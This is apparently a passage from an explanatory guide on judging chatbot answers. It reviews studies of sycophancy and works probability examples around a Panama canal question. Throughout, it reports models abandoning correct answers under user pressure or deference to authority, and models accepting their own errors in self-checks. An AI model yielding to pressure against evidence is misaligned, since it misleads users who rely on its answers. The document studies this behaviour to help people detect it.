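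Some current models resist false appeals to authority almost completely, at least where they can calculate the answer. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models correct solutions to engineering problems about the forces in a truss, a framework of straight bars. A simulated student insisted that each solution was wrong because friends, a professor and the textbook's answer key all had a different result. Depending on the model, they rejected between 1.6% and 50.0% of the correct solutions to problems they had solved themselves. The researchers didn't also ask about the correct solutions in neutral words, so some of those rejections may reflect a general readiness to find fault.

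### Claims from people other than the user

A model that gives in to a user may seem to be trying to please them. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested that explanation on four recent models: Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna. They took questions each model answered correctly, added a sentence endorsing a tempting wrong option, and varied who endorsed it.

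The models followed the user more often than they followed an ordinary third party, such as a friend who had looked at the question. But they followed experts, textbooks and groups of agreeing sources much more often than they followed the user. When the user and a more trustworthy source endorsed different wrong answers, a model that changed its answer usually sided with the source. A source also had more influence when its stated accuracy on earlier answers was higher (20%, 50% or 90%).

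In another experiment, the researchers told the models that either the user or only an independent grader would see the answer, and that the score depended only on correctness. The user's false belief shifted the answers by about the same amount in both cases. The researchers also used a separate task, in which the best choice depended on who would receive the reply, to check that the models could use this information. Telling a model that you won't mind being contradicted is therefore unlikely to make its agreement much more trustworthy.

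Shapira and colleagues conclude that the models treat a claim in their input as evidence and give too much weight to the user's unsupported claims. This fits Yao and colleagues' finding that base models, which have not been trained as assistants, shifted further in response to a claim from a professor than to one from an unreliable source.

A model can sensibly treat a user's claim as evidence when the evidence exists, but it often can't check that it does. In the experiments by Shapira and colleagues, most models shifted nearly as much when a user merely reported a lookup tool's answer as when they received a genuine tool result. If the canal user writes, "My atlas puts Panama City at 80.5° west", the model may reasonably switch to "no", since that would place the city west of Colón. The researchers judge whether the support available at the time warrants a change, so this one could count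 as reasonable even though the new answer is false. But the user has learned only what follows from their own reading of the atlas, and if they misread it, the model has repeated the mistake.

### Models that are too hard to move

Users need selective updating, which means that the model changes its answer when given good evidence but not when given only pressure. A model that ignored every claim in its input would never give in to pressure, but nobody could correct it.

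Claude Opus 5 gave in to users less often than Claude Sonnet 5, adopting the answer that a user endorsed in 21% of cases, compared with 78% for Sonnet. But it was also much less likely to adopt an answer that a credible source endorsed, doing so in 27% of cases, compared with 98% for Sonnet. In half of the questions in this comparison, the model had started with a wrong answer and the suggested answer was right. So even if Opus accepted no wrong answers, an average of 27% means that it turned down at least 46% of the right answers that credible sources offered.

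Sonnet had the opposite problem. It adopted an average of 98% of the suggested answers over two equal halves, so it must have adopted at least 96% in each and hardly distinguished good suggestions from bad ones. Its agreement with an apparently credible source is therefore almost no evidence that the source is right.

The models in these experiments could reply only with the letter of an option. Both may be more selective in conversation, where they can write out their reasoning. Anthropic has reported that Sonnet 5 is less sycophantic than its predecessor, and the 78% rate is more consistent with that report if the one-letter replies raised that rate.

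Shapira and colleagues also tried instructions that discouraged the models from deferring to the user. These reduced deference to both users and credible sources, and the two reductions were closely correlated (0.87 for the four recent models). In two small open models, the researchers then set to zero 1,000 of the weights that supported sycophancy, about one in every ten million weights in the model. The models gave way to users less often but also accepted fewer corrections from credible sources. Their scores on general tests barely changed.

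Training can have the same side effect. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models with two kinds of follow-up message. If the model's first answer was right, the user suggested a wrong one and asked, "Are you sure?" If the first answer was wrong, the model received a reference note with evidence for the right one. Before any extra training, Qwen3-8B dropped 17% of its right answers and corrected 54% of its wrong ones, averaged over four sets of questions. Llama-3.1-8B dropped 71% and corrected 61%.

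The researchers then trained the models to prefer replies that kept a right answer under pressure. On one set of fact-checking questions, the rate at which Llama-3.1-8B dropped right answers fell by 32.9 percentage points, but the rate at which it corrected wrong ones also fell, by 53.7 points. The three models that yielded less after this training each made fewer warranted corrections on three of the four question sets. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (Beigi, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes the same fault in earlier methods, which left models stubbornly defending wrong answers.

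This trade-off isn't inevitable. On questions about obscure people and things, the same training made Llama-3.1-8B yield less and correct itself more. Training that model on both goals together cut the number of sets with a trade-off from three to one, though Qwen3-8B still did badly with this training. Lee argues that the conflict between resisting pressure and accepting correction comes partly from tests that cut the model's reasoning short. However, Lee tested only a bare challenge, so this may not hold for arguments.

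How a user introduces good evidence also matters. When Ma and colleagues introduced the same note with "I think" instead of calling it a reference note, the average correction rate fell by 7 to 15 points in all four models. A user with real evidence should therefore paste in the source itself, since a model may discount the same facts if they are presented as the user's opinion.

*SycoBench-600* (Sinha, 2026) measures selectivity directly by checking whether a model accepts correct suggestions and resists incorrect ones. It has 600 multiple-choice items in eight subject areas. Selectivity varied substantially among seven widely used assistants, and models that readily changed their answers weren't necessarily selective.

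### When standing firm is evidence

Suppose the canal user gives their argument and the model still answers "yes". How far this should reassure the user depends on what the model would have done if "yes" had been wrong. As with bare pushback, let k be the cave rate and c the correction rate, here after an argument for the opposite answer. On a yes or no question, the likelihood ratio is still k / c if the model gives way. If it holds, the ratio is:

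**(1 − k) / (1 − c)**

A stubborn model might give way 5% of the time whether it is right or wrong. Both ratios are then 1, so the chance that "yes" is right stays at 79% whether the model holds or gives way. A selective model might abandon 5% of its right answers and 65% of its wrong ones. The chance that "yes" is right then rises to 91% if the model holds and falls to 23% if it gives way.

The stubborn model and the selective one are equally good at keeping right answers, and they might write identical replies about the canal. But only the selective model's sticking to its answer is evidence that the answer is right, because it would probably have changed its answer if the user had been right.

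c also depends on how good the user's arguments are. People sometimes hold a true belief for a bad reason, and a model may be right to reject the reason even though its own answer is wrong. For example, "The Pacific lies west of the Americas" would be a poor argument for "no" even if the canal did run west. When the user's argument is weak, the model's rejection of it is weaker evidence for the model's answer.

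### Putting both sides in fresh conversations

These studies suggest a more controlled version of the probe, in which the user's argument competes with an equally polished argument for the other side. None of them tested the whole procedure, so it is an inference from their results. For the canal, it would run as follows, with memory off and each step in a fresh conversation:

1. Ask for the best case for "no" in about 100 words, including the argument that the Pacific lies west of the Americas.
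2. Ask for the best case for "yes" at the same length.
3. Present the case for "no" as a colleague's and ask whether its conclusion is right.
4. Present the case for "yes" in the same way.
5. Present both as the views of two colleagues, and ask which is right and where the other goes wrong. Then repeat this with the order reversed.

Kim and Khashabi's comparison, which showed the model both answers together, is the closest existing test. Models made better decisions this way than under any form of objection tested, measured by the gap between the wrong answers and the right answers they dropped. Kim and Khashabi recommend that users who want to correct a model present the disagreement as an evaluation in a new session.

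A fresh conversation isn't enough by itself. On the algebra problems in SycEval, 8.1% of replies changed from right to wrong when the objection came in a separate conversation, compared with 3.5% when it followed the model's answer. In the separate conversation, the model had the user's claim but no earlier answer of its own, so the opposing argument is included to take the place of that answer.

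Calling the author a colleague removes the extra weight that models give to the user's claims. Both authors need the same standing, because making one a professor would add authority to that side without adding a reason. The same model should also write both cases, since a stronger model could make the worse side more persuasive. If the model refuses to write one of them, the user shouldn't treat the refusal as a sign that the other side is right. Nikeghbal and colleagues found that models refused to argue for a wrong option almost as often when they didn't know the right answer as when they did.

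An example with invented rates shows why the second argument matters. Suppose a model accepts 90% of polished arguments for right answers and 50% of those for wrong ones, and its two verdicts are independent. If the user presents only the case for "no" and the model accepts it, the chance that "yes" is right falls from 79% to 68%. If the user also presents the case for "yes", there are four possible results.

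| Accepts the case for "yes" | Accepts the case for "no" | Probability if "yes" is right | Probability if "no" is right | Chance that "yes" is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 45% | 5% | 97% |
| Yes | Yes | 45% | 45% | 79% |
| No | No | 5% | 5% | 79% |
| No | Yes | 5% | 45% | 30% |

If the model accepts both cases, its agreement with the user's argument is no evidence that the argument is right. Without the second conversation, the user would have mistaken that agreement for support. If the model accepts only the case for "no", the user has good reason to doubt its original answer.

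If the model has learned something false about Panama, its verdicts won't be independent, because the same error will affect how it judges both arguments. Suppose, as in the earlier example of resampling, that 4 of every 7 wrong answers are systematic errors, and that in those cases the model reacts exactly as it would if "yes" were right. The 97% in the table then drops to 86%, and the 30% rises to 47%. The last step of the procedure can still help with such an error. To explain where one argument fails, the model has to give a reason, such as the direction in which the isthmus curves, and the user can check that on a map.

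## Putting the results together

A user who has run several probes can multiply the odds that the AI is right by each result's likelihood ratio, if the results are independent. They may not be, because the answer, the reasons for it and its defence all come from one model, and a single error in the model can produce all three. The user's choices about which answers to probe, in what order and when to stop can also bias the user's conclusion.

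### Three results with one cause

Suppose the model says "yes" to the canal question again in a fresh conversation, gives a plausible-sounding reason, and keeps its answer after "Are you sure?" Assume, using invented rates, that each result occurs in 90% of cases where the model is right and 45% where it is wrong, a likelihood ratio of 2. If the results are independent, their joint ratio is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. The odds that the model is right then rise from 27:7 to 216:7, or a 97% chance.

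Now suppose all three results have the same cause. In 45% of the wrong cases, the model has learned a falsehood about Panama, and it passes all three probes by repeating, explaining and defending it. In the other 55% it is guessing, and fails all three. In 90% of the right cases it has learned the fact well and passes them all. Each result still has a ratio of 2 by itself, but the second and third now appear whenever the first does, so they add no evidence. The joint ratio is therefore 2, and the chance that the model is wrong is 11%. A user who multiplied the three ratios would put it at 3%.

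Most real cases fall somewhere between these two. The correct calculation uses a ratio for the second result that counts only the cases that have already produced the first:

**posterior odds = prior odds × ratio of the first result × ratio of the second, given the first**

Researchers have rarely measured that last ratio for the probes a chatbot user runs, but related work suggests it is often close to 1. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, had six small open models answer questions about medical images and then judge, in a fresh conversation, whether the answers were right. The models accepted 71% of the wrong answers. Each model was more likely to accept its own errors than other models' errors, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high, even though the prompt didn't name the author. When the models solved the questions again without seeing their wrong answers, they made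 the same or a compatible error 79% of the time, so hiding the earlier answer usually didn't remove the cause of the mistake.

This problem affects failed checks less, because a shared false belief helps a model pass. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) examined ten AI agents that checked their own work on command-line tasks. When a check failed, the result was wrong 93% of the time, but many wrong results passed.

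Different models can share errors too. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how many independent judges a group of n models is worth:

**effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)**

Here ρ is the average correlation between the models' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the models always err together. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each picked the better of two replies about 92% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. The three were therefore equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4 independent judges. The formula measures how much information the votes provide, but doesn't predict how often a majority will be right. The errors of leading models were almost unrelated to those of small open models (a correlation of 0.07), yet a majority of 11 models of both kinds was right slightly less often than a majority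 of Sol, Opus and Grok.

### Pushing until the model agrees

In Lee's experiment, Qwen3-4B gave up 13.6% of its right answers after one challenge. If every further challenge had the same independent chance of success, the model would keep a right answer through five challenges 48% of the time (0.864 to the fifth power), and a mistaken user would get it to agree the other 52%. The model corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers after one challenge, so on the same assumption it would correct a wrong answer within five challenges 94% of the time.

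The table applies these rates to the canal, starting from a 79% chance that "yes" is right.

| What the user knows | Chance that "yes" is right |
|---|---|
| The model gave way on the first push | 55% |
| The model gave way at some point in five pushes | 68% |
| The model gave way only on the fifth push | 87% |
| The model held through all five | 97% |

In the third row, the model ends up agreeing with the user, but the user should be more confident in "yes" than at the start. The model would probably have abandoned a wrong answer sooner, so its four refusals are stronger evidence than its final agreement. A user who remembers only that "it finally agreed with me" is in the second row at best. With enough pushes, the model abandons nearly every answer, right or wrong, so its eventual agreement is no evidence that the user is right.

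In practice, repeated pushes aren't independent. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, had nine models give verdicts on borderline material, such as whether a text was toxic, and then challenged them ten times. Expressing mild doubt changed 14.0% of the two-option verdicts on the first push and 26.7% by the tenth. If each push had independently changed 14.0% of the remaining verdicts and none had changed back, 78% would have changed by the tenth. Repeating the same mild challenge had almost no effect after the second push, so an AI keeping its answer through all five pushes would be weaker evidence than the table suggests.

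A user who brings a new argument each time is more like the study's adaptive persuader, another model that wrote each challenge in response to the conversation so far. It changed 30.5% of the two-option verdicts on the first push and had changed 54.5% by the tenth. Across the tasks with known answers, 70% of the changes it produced were away from the correct label.

Continued pushing also makes a model's final answer depend less on its first. *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (He, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2025) tested older models by repeating challenges such as "Think again" nine times. It treated each turn as a chance to move from right to wrong or back. If the cave rate k and the correction rate c stay constant, accuracy settles at c / (c + k) whatever it was at the start. This fraction is also Lee's break-even threshold, which is 76%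 for Qwen3-4B. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, long-run accuracy was on average about 8 points below first-answer accuracy. Repeating the question without a challenge changed accuracy by no more than 2.8 points, so most of the loss came from the challenges.

People also stop early when they like a result. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* describes an experiment by the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez, who gave people a strip of paper that supposedly tested for an enzyme deficiency. They told some people that green meant they had the deficiency, and others that it meant they were healthy. The strip never changed colour, and those hoping for green waited much longer before accepting the result.

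Users can avoid this bias by deciding beforehand how many probes to use, what kind, and what each result would mean. A user who recorded every push and every refusal could stop at any time without bias, because the calculation would use the whole record, but few users would keep one.

### Probing only unwelcome answers

Users have little incentive to challenge an answer they agree with. Kelly, in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, discusses a 1979 experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same mixed set of studies on whether it deters murder. Both sides became more convinced of what they already believed. Kelly argues that this happens because people examine unwelcome evidence harder, and often find real flaws in it, but don't search welcome evidence for the same flaws. Edwards and Smith (1996) had already described this idea as widely accepted.

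Each objection may be sound, but the evidence that survives is a biased sample. Kelly concludes that anyone who knows about this tendency should be less confident in the beliefs it has probably favoured.

The same thing can happen with a chatbot. If the model is right on 90 of 100 questions and the user on 70, with independent errors, they agree on 66, and the user is right on 63 of those (95%). Suppose the user pushes back up to five times on each of the other 34, stopping if the model agrees. At the independent rates from Lee's experiment, the model gives way on 14 of the 27 questions where it was right and on nearly all of the 7 where it was wrong. It now agrees with the user on about 87 questions, but the user is right on only 80% of them, down from 95%.

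This also lowers accuracy. If the user adopts the model's answer whenever the model sticks to it, they end up right on 83 questions. They would be right on 89 if they pushed back at most once per disagreement, and on 90 if they accepted the model's answers unchallenged.

The philosopher Kevin Dorst says in MIT's *How do reasonable people disagree?* that "it makes sense to scrutinize surprising information more than unsurprising information." In the example, the model is wrong on 7 of the 34 disagreements (21%) but only 3 of the 66 agreements (5%), so an hour spent checking disagreements will uncover more errors. But it won't uncover the three errors that the user and the model share, and checking disagreements more closely doesn't justify counting the times the model changes its answer while ignoring the times it doesn't. A user can keep most of the benefit by concentrating on disagreements,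 using the same fixed plan each time, and occasionally running that plan on an important answer they welcome.

Users also seem less likely to question a reply that looks finished. Anthropic's *AI fluency index* compared conversations in which Claude produced an artifact, such as a document or a program, with conversations in which it didn't. Users who got an artifact were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to ask for the model's reasoning. But a polished product is no less likely to contain a mistake, and Anthropic notes that Claude struggles most with the most complex tasks. The figures don't measure whether users liked the answers.

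### Why the order matters

Kelly accepts that the order in which someone acquires a body of evidence shouldn't affect what it is reasonable to believe. Two published studies stay the same whichever one a user reads first. But probes create evidence, and each message in a chat becomes part of the input for the next reply, so the order of the probes can change the evidence they produce.

Fresh conversations should come first, before the user has revealed a view anywhere. If the app has saved a note about the dispute, the note can influence later answers, even to a neutrally worded question. The user may also find it harder to word the question fairly after a long argument.

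Users should ask for checkable reasons before they push back, because a model that has given way will explain its new answer. In *MedPRESS* (2026), which tested models on medical conversations with insistent patients, models agreed with something unsafe in 5.9% of their first replies, 58.5% after one push and 75.7% after the last. A user who asked for reasons only after the last push would mostly get a defence of the patient's view.

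A model's confidence after a reversal doesn't show whether its new answer is right, either. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026), models that abandoned a right answer under pressure gave their new, wrong answer an average probability of 92%. A model that has just been talked into a mistake can therefore look as sure as one with the right answer.

### One disagreement from start to finish

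Before starting, the canal user writes down "no" and the following plan:

1. Ask the neutral question in five fresh conversations.
2. Ask the negated question, "Is the Pacific end further west?", in another.
3. Ask for a fact that an atlas could confirm, and for a fuller explanation.
4. Ask "Are you sure?" once.
5. Look up the fact.

The table starts with 340 such disagreements and, at each step, keeps only the cases that match the result. The rates are illustrative. From the second step on, they apply only to the remaining cases, to account for the dependence between probes.

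| Step | Result | Right cases left | Wrong cases left | Chance that "yes" is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | The user says "no", the model "yes" | 270 | 70 | 79% |
| 1 | All five say "yes" | 270 | 41 | 87% |
| 2 | The model says "no", consistent with its answer | 257 | 35 | 88% |
| 3 | Two longitudes and a fluent explanation | 257 | 35 | 88% |
| 4 | The model gives way | 35 | 7.5 | 82% |
| 5 | The atlas confirms the longitudes | 34.5 | 0.1 | Over 99% |

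The first step assumes, as in the earlier example of resampling, that 40 of the 70 wrong answers are systematic errors and the other 30 recur half the time. Requiring five matching answers removes nearly all of those 30. The negation check then helps less than it did by itself in the earlier example, where it produced a rise from 79% to 84%, because most of the wrong answers that would fail it have already been removed. The table therefore assumes that 95% of the right answers and 85% of the remaining wrong ones pass the check.

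The third step should not change the user's confidence yet. The model's three confident paragraphs about the isthmus make the user feel surer, but a model with a false belief could write them just as well. The longitudes will count as evidence once the user has looked them up. Until then, the user only needs to write them down, along with the answer they support.

In the fourth step, the model apologises and switches to "no". At Lee's rates, a reversal has a likelihood ratio of about 0.31, which would lower the chance that "yes" is correct from 88% to 70%. But Lee's models gave their first answers without reasoning, and here the fresh conversations have already removed most of the errors that another attempt would fix. The table therefore uses half of Lee's correction rate, 22%, which lowers the chance only to 82%. A user who stopped here would think the AI had conceded and would probably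 leave with the wrong answer.

The plan still includes checking the atlas, which puts Panama City at about 79.5° west and Colón at 79.9°. If the user has a 1% chance of misreading it, the result has a ratio of 99, and the chance that "yes" is right rises above 99%. If the atlas had shown the opposite, the chance would have dropped below 5%. Without any other probes, the same reading would have raised the chance from 79% to over 99%.

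### When to check outside the chat

The worked case also shows when asking the model again stops being worthwhile. The first fresh conversation exposes about 15 of the 70 wrong answers, while checking an atlas would expose nearly all of them, so the atlas is the better use of time unless it takes about five times as long as opening a new chat. After five matching answers, 41 wrong answers remain. A sixth chat would expose about half of one on average, while the atlas would still expose nearly all of them. The atlas is then the better choice even if it takes 80 times as long, which is almost half an hour if a new chat takes 20 seconds.

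Whether either check is worth making depends on how serious a mistake would be. An 88% chance may be enough for a pub quiz but not for a dose of medicine. Under Sethi's condition, the expected repairs from any attempt at correction, minus the expected harm, must exceed its cost.

An outside source helps only if it addresses the question. Asking again up to the fifth turn corrected only two of the 81 persistent errors that Tran studied. In related tests on several small models, a retrieved sentence containing the answer corrected 67% to 76% of such errors. A sentence without the answer corrected at most 16%, and in the worst case made a model abandon 70% of its right answers. A user who pastes a search result into the chat should first check that it says where the two cities are. They can also read the result without asking the model to interpret it.

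If the user can't find a source, asking a different company's model is usually better than asking the first model more questions. *Verify when Uncertain* (2025) found that methods for detecting errors from one model's samples already perform nearly as well as those samples allow. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) tested ways of choosing among 12 solutions that one model had written to each problem in a mathematics competition. Picking the solution that other models agreed with gave the right answer 56.7% of the time, compared with 36.7% for picking the first model's most common answer and 30.0% for asking a single model to verify the solutions.

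In the canal example, a user with an atlas or a search engine should look up the two longitudes first, because that takes less time than opening five new chats.
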